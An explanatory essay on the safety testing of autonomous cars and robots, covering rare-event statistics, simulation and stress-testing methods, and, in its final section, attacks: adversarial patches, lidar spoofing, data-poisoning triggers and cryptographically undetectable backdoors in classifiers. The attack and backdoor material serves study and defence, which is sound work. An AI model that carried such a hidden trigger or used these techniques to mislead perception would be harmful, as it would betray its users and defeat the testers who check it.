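Testing also makes a machine safer, because engineers fix the problems they find. The size of the improvement depends on how many different hazards there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrated this with two imaginary worlds, described here with smaller numbers than in the original. In both worlds, a car initially meets a hazard it cannot handle once per 100,000 miles, and engineers perfectly fix how it handles each kind of hazard after the first encounter. The worlds differ only in the number of kinds of hazard. One has ten and the other has a million, all equally common within each world.

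| | Ten kinds | A million kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between hazards of one particular kind | 1 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds found in 10 million test miles | 10 | About 100 |
| Share of the risk removed | Over 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Test miles needed to halve the risk | 690,000 | 69 billion |

In the world with a million kinds of hazard, fixing a hundred of them increases the distance the car travels between hazards from 100,000 miles to 100,010. In Koopman's own example, a billion miles of testing finds 1% of 100,000 kinds of surprise. Fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

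Engineers call the distribution of events heavy-tailed when very many kinds of event are each very rare but together make up much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that with such a tail, simply driving, failing and fixing in a repeated cycle might never achieve acceptable safety.

Sequences of ordinary events can quickly add up to a million kinds. Suppose that 100 kinds of event can happen around a home robot, such as a doorbell ringing or a child running in, and that one of them, chosen at random, happens each minute. Three minutes then allow $100^3$, or one million, possible sequences. The twenty prototypes would meet any particular sequence about once in 104 days, while ten thousand robots in homes would meet it about five times a day. Most sequences are harmless, but a test programme of a few months could easily miss one that is not.

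On real roads, ordinary things sometimes appear in combinations that cause trouble for a self-driving car. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough of these combinations for the policy to learn the difference.

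The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a good fix can cover many related hazards. If each fix covered 1,000 of the million kinds, 10 million test miles would remove about 10% of the risk. To remove 90%, each fix would have to cover about 23,000 kinds. Some training does carry over in this way. The policy that learned to avoid obstacles in some tasks in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also avoided them in others. But Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails to correct even the case engineers chose the new data for.

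### Why rare events also starve training

A network learns from rare events only if its training data contain enough of them. At each training step, software calculates how each example in a batch would change the network's parameters, then averages the results to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move. If one example in a million shows a dangerous situation and each batch has 1,000 examples, about 999 of every 1,000 batches contain no dangerous situation.

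Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, name this problem the curse of rarity and show how severe it can be. They assume that the effects of ordinary examples cancel out on average, so that only dangerous ones show which way the parameters should move. They also assume that a single example's effect is typically about as large in either group. Let $p$ be the share of dangerous examples. If engineers set the contribution of every ordinary example to zero, the estimated gradient is still right on average, and its variance falls sharply:

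$$\frac{\text{variance with all examples}}{\text{variance with dangerous examples only}} \ge \frac{1}{p}$$

The ordinary examples add noise without adding information. When $p$ is one in a million, engineers who keep these examples need at least a million times as much data to reach the same precision. Liu and Feng note that real training meets these conditions only approximately, mainly at the start.

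Existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, according to Liu and Feng, but the ratio of ordinary to dangerous situations in driving often exceeds a million to 1. Sequences of errors are rarer still. Safer cars make the shortage worse because they produce fewer dangerous situations to learn from.

Training only on dangerous examples requires someone to identify them, and engineers cannot identify examples of a hazard that nobody has recognised. In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng warn that crashes are not enough, since the policy also needs near misses to learn which actions prevent a crash. They also place some hope in better generalisation, since people usually learn to drive in under a hundred hours. But a learner driver already has many years of experience with people, weather and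 moving objects.

Liu and Feng regard the rarity of dangerous events as the main difficulty, and consider it not essential whether their distribution has a long tail. This is right for the rule of three, which depends only on the total failure rate. But the tail matters for finding and fixing hazards, because the prospects for doing so differ greatly between Koopman's two worlds, even though their total failure rates are the same.

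### Estimating what nobody has seen

Nobody knows how many kinds of hazard a real robot faces, but the records of a test programme contain clues. One method comes from the coupon collector's problem. A person who collects picture cards, one per packet, soon gets duplicates, and the last few cards take the longest to find. With $k$ equally common cards, the expected number of packets is

$$k\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

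Hauer and colleagues (2019) used this reasoning to judge whether recorded traffic contains every type of driving scenario that testers need. If there are 100 equally common types, testers need an average of 519 recorded scenarios to see them all, and about 760 for a 95% chance of doing so. But if one type makes up only one scenario in 10,000, they need about 30,000 recordings for a 95% chance of catching that type alone. To calculate these numbers, testers must already know how many types exist and how rare the rarest is, which is usually what they want to find out.

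The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does not need the number of types. If engineers have recorded $N$ events, and $N_1$ kinds of event appear exactly once in the records, then

$$P(\text{the next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose a company's home robots have recorded 200 unexpected situations, 60 of which were of a kind recorded only once. The chance that the next unexpected situation will be of a new kind is about 60/200, or 30%. If the robots meet an unexpected situation every 50 hours, they will meet a new kind about every 167 hours.

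To see why this works, let kind $i$ have probability $p_i$. It appears exactly once in $N$ records with probability $N p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$. Adding up all the kinds and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\frac{E[N_1]}{N} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The right-hand side is also the expected total probability of the kinds missing from $N-1$ records. Kinds that have appeared once therefore indicate how much is still unseen.

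This estimate can distinguish Koopman's two worlds early. After a million miles, the car has met about ten hazards in either world, provided the engineers keep recording hazards they have already fixed. If there are ten kinds of hazard, about four kinds will have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is around 40%. If there are a million kinds, the ten hazards are almost certainly all different, which makes the estimate 100%. After 100 hazards, the estimate is close to 0% with ten kinds and close to 100% with a million.

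The estimate gives the probability of meeting a new kind of hazard, but not what the hazard will be or how much harm it could do. It also depends on how people sort the records. If engineers file garden hoses and power cables together as "cable on the floor", fewer kinds appear only once and the estimate falls, although the robot is no safer. The records also omit any event that nobody notices.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that harm from the heavy-tailed hazards that remain after deployment is too likely to ignore. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, accordingly requires companies to track safety indicators in the field and use what they learn to improve the vehicles.

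### Independent trials in an unchanging world

All these calculations assume that trials are independent and that neither the world nor the software changes. Independence fails when one condition affects many robots at once. If a city has a severe ice storm once every ten years on average, a driverless fleet there has a 90% chance of getting through a year without one. That chance is the same for 100 cars as for 10,000, because they all drive through the same winter. For a 95% chance of encountering such a storm, the company would have to drive for 30 years in one city or for one year in 30 cities with unrelated weather. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 was a rare condition of this kind, and it left many Waymos waiting for confirmation at the same time.

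The world also changes as cities rebuild junctions, shops sell new kinds of scooter, and pedestrians learn how the cars react. Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), warns that any such change may invalidate earlier miles as evidence. The benchmark for human drivers changes too. Kalra and Paddock note that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

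Software usually changes faster than either. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) reports that New York's 13,437 taxis drove about 941 million miles a year. A driverless fleet of that size would cover about 78 million miles a month, so if the company updated the software every month, no version would reach 275 million miles. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman makes the same objection to a record of 300 million miles without a death, since a change made yesterday could have made the car worse. After Waymo's August 2025 update, for example, some cars drove past stopped school buses.

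Resetting the count of test miles to zero after every software update would be too strict. A new voice for passenger announcements should leave the braking unchanged, so the miles driven before the update still provide some evidence about the braking. But Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and without one engineers cannot calculate how much of the old evidence applies to the new version.

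### What a large fleet can prove

Kalra and Paddock based their timescales on 100 cars, and much larger fleets would cover the same miles sooner. A fleet the size of New York's taxis would cover 275 million miles in three and a half months and 11 billion in about 12 years. Jones (2025) calculated in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that 100,000 cars would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, which is enough to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. If each car drove as far per year as a New York taxi, the fleet would need 15 months.

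By December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven roughly 100 million miles with no human driver, according to CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles Before We Can Trust the Trend Lines* (2025). At the national rates for human drivers, that distance would bring about 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and one death. It is enough to show a 20% improvement in crashes, or an improvement of at least 25% in injuries. It shows very little about deaths, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of driving that far without killing anyone. National averages are only a rough benchmark for city driving, but a better benchmark would not make 100 million miles enough to compare death rates.

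Fleets can therefore measure the rates of harms that are frequent and reliably recorded, as long as the software and the places stay similar enough for the miles to be comparable. After billions of miles, they can also measure death rates. But measuring a rate precisely does not identify its causes. In the world with a million kinds of hazard, a fleet the size of New York's taxis would meet about 9,400 hazards in a year, which is enough to measure the overall rate to within about 2%, but fixing every one of them would remove less than 1% of the risk.

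## Can simulation and directed search find the rare cases?

In a simulator, engineers can make a rare event happen as often as they like. Suppose a child runs in front of a home robot on one errand in 1,000, and the robot hits the child in one of every 100 such cases. The robot then hits a child on one errand in 100,000. Engineers who simulated ordinary errands would need about 10 million of them to see 100 collisions. If they put a child in half of the runs, they would need about 20,000.

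### Importance sampling

In those 20,000 runs the robot has a collision 500 times as often as in real use. To recover the real rate, engineers give each failure a weight. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in ordinary use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $I(x_i)$ is 1 when the robot fails in run $i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, I(x_i)$$

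This method is called importance sampling. A run with a child has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so 100 collisions in 20,000 runs give a collision rate of 100 × 0.002/20,000, or one in 100,000. If the engineers later learn that children run in front of the robot on one errand in 100, they can change the weight to 0.02 and get the new rate, one in 10,000, without more runs.

The method is less reliable for failures that the engineers did not target. Suppose the robot also spills hot tea on someone once in every 100,000 errands without a child, which doubles the total rate of harm. The 10,000 runs without a child would have only about a 10% chance of including a spill, so the engineers would probably report half the true rate. If a spill did occur, its weight of 1.998 would raise the estimate to about one in 9,000 errands.

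### Learning where the danger is

Engineers often don't know which situations are dangerous, so software has to learn this from earlier simulation runs. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues simulated a self-driving car among five other vehicles on two kilometres of Californian highway. Their software could vary about 500 numbers, including the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and part of the neural network that imitated human drivers. After each batch of runs, it used the cross-entropy method to shift its sampling towards situations similar to the most dangerous 1%.

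The trained software produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. It had learned to box the car in and to make the vehicles behind it go 20% faster. It also produced many sideswipes, partly because the researchers measured danger by the time to a collision, calculated from the car's centre, and a vehicle that hits the side gets closer to the centre than one that hits the front or back.

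Another approach breaks a tiny probability into larger ones. A one-in-100,000 event might consist of five stages, each reached by one in ten of the runs that reached the stage before. Software can estimate the probability of each stage from a modest number of runs and multiply the results. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, developed a smoother version that moves a group of simulations gradually towards failure. They tested it on a simulated rocket landing in wind described by 100 numbers. The rocket missed its landing pad about twice in 100,000 attempts. With the same number of simulations, their method's estimate had a mean squared error about 100 times smaller than that of plain sampling.

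The method also distinguished between two car-racing programs with similar average scores, 903 and 899. One scored disastrously low about 2.6 times as often as the other.

In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo (2024) simulated 32 continuations of each of 44,911 recorded stretches of driving and counted the most dangerous 1% of stretches as near-accidents. Their software predicts how dangerous each stretch is and how uncertain that prediction is. It then simulates the stretches that would reduce the uncertainty most, sometimes with only five continuations to save computing time.

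After the equivalent of 50 full simulations, the software selected about 2,250 stretches to simulate in full. These contained 51% of the near-accidents, compared with 5% for a random selection, and the variance of the estimated rate was 15 times smaller. The cross-entropy method found only 10% because its search had concentrated on some kinds of dangerous situation and missed others.

### Training the traffic to be dangerous

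Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reported much larger gains. They trained the vehicles around a self-driving car to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move at selected moments. This kind of training also works poorly when the relevant events are rare, so the researchers removed every moment from the training data when a crash was not a realistic possibility. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the software learned to cause crashes, whereas it had learned nothing useful from the full data.

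Each test was a 400-metre drive. In simulated ordinary traffic, the researchers would have needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. With the trained traffic they needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in 0.32% of the tests with trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic, and the weights corrected for this. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks with computer-generated traffic around it. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary traffic would have required over 20 million.

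The more common an event is in ordinary runs, the less a search can increase its frequency. If near-accidents make up 1% of ordinary runs, as in the Waymo study, a search can make them at most 100 times as frequent. Feng and colleagues' car crashed in only about one in six million ordinary tests, so a search could increase its crash rate by a much larger factor.

### The likeliest path to failure

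Almost any car will crash if another swerves into it at the last moment, so a search that finds a crash has not necessarily found a fault. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the *likeliest* sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. A disturbance $x_t$ can be a gust of wind, a sensor error or another road user's movement. If $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at moment $t$, the software maximises

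$$\prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to a failure at the end}$$

Suppose a robot fails if a pedestrian makes a one-in-a-million leap, and also fails if three independent sensor errors occur in a row, each with a probability of one in 20. The three errors together have a probability of one in 8,000, so a search for the most likely failure should return the errors rather than the leap.

The software learns by trial and error. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. At the end it receives a bonus if the system failed, and otherwise a penalty that grows with the distance from failure, so a near miss is penalised less than a harmless run.

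Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. They also built a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. Engineers could use this version to check a software update. This check might have caught the fault that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, if the simulator contained school buses with flashing lights.

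Researchers have since extended such searches. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used deep neural networks to find more likely failures, but left more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians to later work. *ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for the boundary between success and failure in robot manipulation, across eight or more chosen settings.

The failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path to failure, especially when risk has a heavy tail. A million different paths, each with a probability of one in a billion, add up to one in 1,000, which is eight times the probability of the three sensor errors.

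### Scenes from generative models

Engineers used to build each object in a simulator by hand, but generative models can now produce traffic and the images a robot's cameras would capture. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a model trained on driving data to steer one vehicle so that it endangers the car under test and responds to what that car does. Researchers still choose that vehicle by hand, while the other vehicles follow a simple formula and the pedestrians repeat recorded movements.

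Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo to simulate robot arms. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the video model receives an image of the scene and the robot's planned movements, and generates what the robot's four cameras would show next. The policy then uses the generated images to plan its next movements. The researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

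The researchers also edited hazards into the images. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed it with scissors still inside. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when the researchers recreated these scenes with real props.

These results weaken the objection that search is limited to a short list of settings, because nobody had to build a model of scissors or list "scissors on a laptop" as a factor beforehand. But the results don't include a failure rate. To calculate one, engineers would need $P(x)$, and nobody knows how often scissors lie on a laptop when someone asks a robot to close it. A video model would probably also miss hazards that images don't show, such as a worn gripper.

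### Hazards that the simulator leaves out

A search cannot find a factor that the simulator does not contain. *Neural Bridge Sampling* assumes that engineers have a model of the operating domain, "so all failures are in the modeled domain by definition". One of its experiments tested a controller for a simple simulated car. Other researchers had proved that the controller would reach its target score from every starting position in a certain range, as long as the car started at rest. When the team gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs, and a search over starting positions alone could not have found these failures.

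Feng and colleagues refer to a scheme that divides driving conditions into six layers, but their study mainly covers two, the shape of the road and the objects moving on it. The other four include weather and temporary changes to the road, so the search would not cover a flood or an overnight construction zone, the hazards behind two of Waymo's recalls in 2026. They say that others could add these layers by collecting more data. *RiskFlow* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic, lists reliance on predefined variables as a limitation of earlier search methods.

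### Too many things to vary

Adding more factors to the simulator makes the search harder. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, analysed a simple case in which a failure occurs only when $d$ independent quantities all exceed a high threshold. A standard form of importance sampling moves the average of each quantity up to its threshold. Each quantity then exceeds the threshold in half of the runs, and all of them do so together with probability

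$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{d}$$

With three quantities, one run in eight produces a failure; with ten, one in 1,024 does, and with 30, about one in a billion. Statisticians usually classify this method as optimal because they analyse it as the event becomes rarer while the number of quantities, $d$, stays fixed.

The example is a hard case because every quantity has to be extreme at once. If a failure depends on only three quantities out of 500, software that identifies those three can still produce it in one run in eight. NIST's findings on conventional software suggest that many failures depend on only a few quantities. But a robot's failure may depend on a long sequence of disturbances, and even a 20-second run with one disturbance every tenth of a second has 200 quantities.

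Researchers restrict large search spaces to make the calculation possible. O'Kelly and colleagues let the average of each number in their driver model move by at most 0.01, partly to keep the drivers realistic. The Waymo team reduced its description of each traffic scene to 12 numbers. Such restrictions can exclude the detail that makes a situation dangerous.

### When the simulator is wrong

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) examines a car that must brake to avoid hitting the one in front. The researchers started with a set of distances and speeds that a simple model classed as safe, assuming that cars brake at 8 metres per second squared. They then tested the set with a second model, in which cars brake at only 3 metres per second squared. From 30 metres per second, a car stops in 56 metres at the first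 rate and 150 metres at the second. The search found collisions near the edge of the supposedly safe set, but only because the researchers had put the weaker braking into the second model.

Many simulator developers report how closely simulated and real results correlate. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between its video model's scores for robot policies and the results of real tests. A high correlation is useful for choosing between policies, but the scores can still be wrong. For example, a simulator that always predicted half the true success rate would have a correlation of 1.

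Simulators can produce failures that would not happen in reality. In DeepMind's study, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else, and the researchers describe contact with small objects as a remaining difficulty. Simulated drivers also cause crashes that people would avoid. Such errors waste time, but engineers can detect them by repeating the scene with real hardware. Failures that the simulator cannot produce are more dangerous, because engineers will not know to test for them. DeepMind's simulated runs lasted eight seconds, for example, so they could not show a mistake whose effects appear after a minute.

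An inaccurate model of ordinary conditions distorts the estimated rate more than it impairs the search. O'Kelly and colleagues note that the rate is meaningful only if engineers can estimate how people normally drive, but that their software can find dangerous situations even when this estimate is wrong. Feng and colleagues call their results unbiased, meaning that the results agree on average with their simulation of ordinary traffic, but that simulation may not match the traffic in a particular city.

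### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no failures because the robot is safe or because the search was poor. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such methods "generally cannot prove the absence of failures". Engineers also cannot rely on the hardest tests alone. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds that self-driving cars can pass a harder test and fail an easier one, and *LIBERO-MOR* finds the same for robot arms.

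Engineers who want a guarantee need an upper limit on the failure rate. Dietrich and colleagues proved one for importance sampling. With confidence $1-\beta$, the true rate is at most

$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the weighted results and $W$ is the largest possible weight. The engineers keep $W$ small by drawing some of their runs from ordinary conditions. If half of the runs come from ordinary conditions, no weight can exceed 2.

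For the home robot and the child, the estimated failure rate after 20,000 runs was one in 100,000, but the formula's upper limit at 95% confidence is about one in 1,100. Nearly all of this limit comes from the last term. About 10,000 runs had no child in them, and even if the robot never failed in those, it could still fail a few times in 10,000 for some other reason, such as the tea. The rule of three would give a tighter limit, about one in 6,700, after 20,000 ordinary errands without a failure.

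Importance sampling compares better with plain sampling as tests get longer. If the sampling matches the dangerous region very closely, ten times as many runs bring the limit about ten times closer to the true rate, compared with about three times closer for plain sampling. DNV adds that any such guarantee depends on whether the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic enough.

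Directed search therefore helps makers find many more failures per hour of testing, and it can give them a failure rate for the hazards they have modelled. Once engineers know that flooded high-speed roads are a problem, they can simulate thousands of them at different depths and speeds and measure how often the car keeps driving. But Waymo restricted driving near such roads only after a real car had driven into a flood.

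## What changes when someone chooses the input on purpose?

Suppose a certain pattern makes a home robot drop whatever it is carrying, and the pattern turns up by chance once in a billion hours of use. Ten thousand robots working day and night would, between them, meet it about once every 11 years, and many makers would accept that risk. But if someone discovers the pattern and prints it on a T-shirt, every robot that sees the T-shirt may drop what it is carrying.

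### From the average case to the worst case

Importance sampling and the rule of three both estimate an average. As before, $P(x)$ is the ordinary probability of input $x$ and $I(x)$ is 1 for a failure, so the failure rate is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,I(x)$$

An attacker has no reason to respect $P$. If $A$ is the set of inputs that the attacker can produce, the relevant quantity is

$$\max_{x \in A} I(x)$$

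This equals 1 if $A$ contains even one input that makes the robot fail, however rare that input is in ordinary use. A billion safe hours are weak evidence that $A$ contains no such input, because those hours may not have included any input from $A$. The attacker can also wait until the maker has finished the policy. If the maker then retrains it to cope with one pattern, the attacker can look for another.

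The set $A$ is much smaller than the set of all inputs. A person with a printer can change part of what a camera sees, but not what the robot's joint sensors measure.

### Why small changes add up

A linear model shows why a policy with many input numbers is easy to mislead. Its output is a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers in an image:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

An attacker raises each number by $e$ if its weight is positive and lowers it by $e$ if its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the output in the same direction, and the total is

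$$e\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_d|) = e\,d\,\bar{w}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the weights have the same size, noise typically changes the output by only $e\sqrt{d}\,\bar{w}$.

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, each with 256 brightness levels. Suppose that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, that the robot stops for an obstacle when $f(x)$ is above zero, and that the output is now 10. Changing every number by one brightness level in a random direction typically moves the output by 0.44, and the chance that this brings it below zero is about 1 in $10^{112}$. An attacker who chooses the directions can lower the output by 197. To make the robot drive on, the attacker needs to change just over 10,000 of the numbers, about 5%, by one level each.

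Neural networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly when an input changes only slightly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs of a related result that does not require linearity. For any non-trivial classifier, a random point in $d$ dimensions very probably lies within a distance of order $\sqrt{d}$ of an input that the classifier treats differently. Changing every number in an image by $e$ moves the image a distance of $e\sqrt{d}$, so a small change to each number can cover that distance. But real images are not random points, so the proofs only suggest why such inputs are common.

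An attacker can also change a small share of the numbers by a large amount. A printed pattern that covers 2% of the image affects about 3,900 numbers. If it changes each by 100 levels, it can move the linear model's output by 390.

### Patterns placed in the scene

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, distinguishes attacks that alter what a robot sees, attacks that feed its sensors false signals, and attacks that plant hidden triggers during training. Much of the work on vision-language-action models concerns adversarial patches, patterns designed to mislead a model when they appear in its camera image.

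Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, tested a patch on a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA. The arm had to put a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without the patch and 5 of 20 with it.

Such a pattern can resemble an ordinary picture, as the patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) do. In simulation, OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch and in 79% to 100% with one, depending on how the researchers made it. In a test of one task on a real arm, the robot froze when the printed patch came into view and resumed when the researchers removed it. An ordinary picture that nobody had designed to mislead the model also raised the failure rate in simulation, to 39.5%, and a home robot could encounter a similar picture on a fridge.

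Attackers do not always need access to the model they want to mislead. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, designed a patch using one version of OpenVLA and tested it on a different, retrained version. The second model's success rate in simulation fell from 98% to 6%. The patch had less effect on versions trained separately for each group of tasks, whose success rate fell from 97% to 43.5%.

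### False signals

Lidar relies on reflected laser light, so an attacker with a laser can send it false reflections or drown out real ones. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, did this to a real vehicle from the roadside. They hid an object from its lidar at least 96% of the time while the vehicle approached at 60 km/h, until it was 20 metres away. At that speed the vehicle covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds.

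That test measured what the lidar detected. To see whether a crash would follow, Sato and colleagues used a vehicle controlled by the self-driving software Autoware. The vehicle failed to detect a mock parked car and hit it. They ran this test at only 5 km/h, on a private road, to avoid damage.

False signals can also cause errors in a vehicle's estimate of its own position. In road tests described in *SLAMSpoof* (2025), they made three common lidar positioning methods wrong by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

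Some false signals require no electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports experiments in which flat mirrors made a lidar detect nonexistent objects or miss real ones. A van carrying a mirrored wardrobe door might have the same effect, so engineers cannot neatly separate deliberate inputs from accidental ones.

### Hidden triggers

A trigger is an input pattern that someone has arranged to set off a particular behaviour. Attackers can plant one by adding a few misleading examples to the training data. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), researchers trained π0.5 on 200 normal demonstrations and two misleading ones for each of four tasks. They then tested it on a real arm with the trigger, an extra blue cup, in the scene. In 46 of 80 runs, the robot ignored its instructions and put the cup on a white plate, as the two misleading demonstrations had taught it. Without the trigger,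 the model completed only 48 of 80 runs.

A trigger can be harder to see than a blue cup. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's starting pose as the trigger, and *Silent Sabotage* (2026) uses the robot's history. Robots in the second study often completed eight to ten out of ten ordinary trials, so a performance test would not have revealed the trigger.

Triggers with several parts are harder to find. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes one that works only when a certain robot state, a certain visual feature and a certain word in the instruction occur together. Testing every pair of conditions would miss it, and testing every group of three would find it only if the testers had all three parts on their list.

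### A trigger that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, testers cannot find some triggers even with a better search.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a customer who pays a company to train a classifier, which in a robot might decide whether the path is clear. A dishonest company returns an altered classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The paper gives two versions of the result, which hide the backdoor in different ways.

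In one version, the company uses a digital signature. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can forge one efficiently without the secret key. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. It reverses its answer if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly like the original.

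To find an input on which the two classifiers differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. If the best way to forge one takes $2^{128}$ steps, a computer that does a trillion steps a second needs about $10^{19}$ years. This version works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Finding such an input is hard even for a tester who knows every weight in the network. But a tester who inspects those weights might notice that the network contains a signature checker, and could then remove it.

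The other version hides the trigger from inspection as well. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first weights the training software picks at random and then leaves unchanged. The company tampers only with these random numbers and otherwise trains the network as agreed. If $h$ is an honest classifier and $\tilde{h}$ an altered one, then for every efficient test $D$ that answers "altered" or "honest",

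$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = \text{altered}] - \Pr[D(h) = \text{altered}]\right| \approx 0$$

The test may use all the weights and all the training data. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. For another, it relies on a different problem that researchers believe to be hard. An efficient solution in either case would remove the guarantee for that type of network.

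Ordinarily, a tester who has run a million safe hours can run another million and halve the upper limit on the failure rate. Here, even a million times more testing would make practically no difference. The result also covers directed search and methods that nobody has invented yet, because any efficient method that worked would break the cryptography.

It also shows that a short rule can be useless for testing. In the signature version, the inputs that change the classifier's behaviour are those with a valid signature, but a maker who knew this rule still could not produce a single example.

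The theorem concerns classifiers, not robot policies, and does not show that honestly trained networks contain such triggers. The version in which the backdoor stays hidden even under full inspection does not cover the large networks in current robots, whose weights all change during training. Signatures would be hard to use through a camera because sensor noise alters the image, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the trigger less fragile. An attacker who can send digital data directly to the robot would avoid this problem.

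Triggers planted only through training data are easier to detect. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if an attacker can teach a network a trigger purely through the labels on training examples, a defender can learn it too. The defender collects as many labelled examples as the attacker used, repeats the attacker's training procedure, and gets a network that recognises the trigger. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theory. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and may not have any until after an incident. The result also doesn't cover the triggers of Goldwasser and colleagues, which enter through the network's weights or random numbers.

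### Defences when the attacker knows about them

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers adapt to it. Some newer lidars recognise their own laser pulses, apparently by the interval between them. Engineers added this feature so that several lidars could work near one another, but it also blocks many false signals. Sato and colleagues used their knowledge of the sensor's scan timing to overcome it. They think a more complex check would be difficult because it would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

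Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that adds random noise to an input several times and averages the classifier's answers. The defence neutralises any trigger that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop those may make the classifier no longer useful.

Wang and colleagues had more success with a defence that checks whether the robot's joint sensors and its vision model place the arm in the same position. Many patches disrupt how a model locates the robot itself, so the two positions differ. The software then blocks the suspicious part of the image. On the real arm, it detected the patch in all 20 attempts, and the robot completed 16 of them, compared with 5 without the defence.

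It also detected an attack in which the researchers added a second robot arm to the simulated image. OpenVLA succeeded in only 1% to 7% of runs with the added arm, compared with 53% to 78% without it. Most defences based on images alone did little better than guessing at detecting the attack, since a robot arm looks natural.

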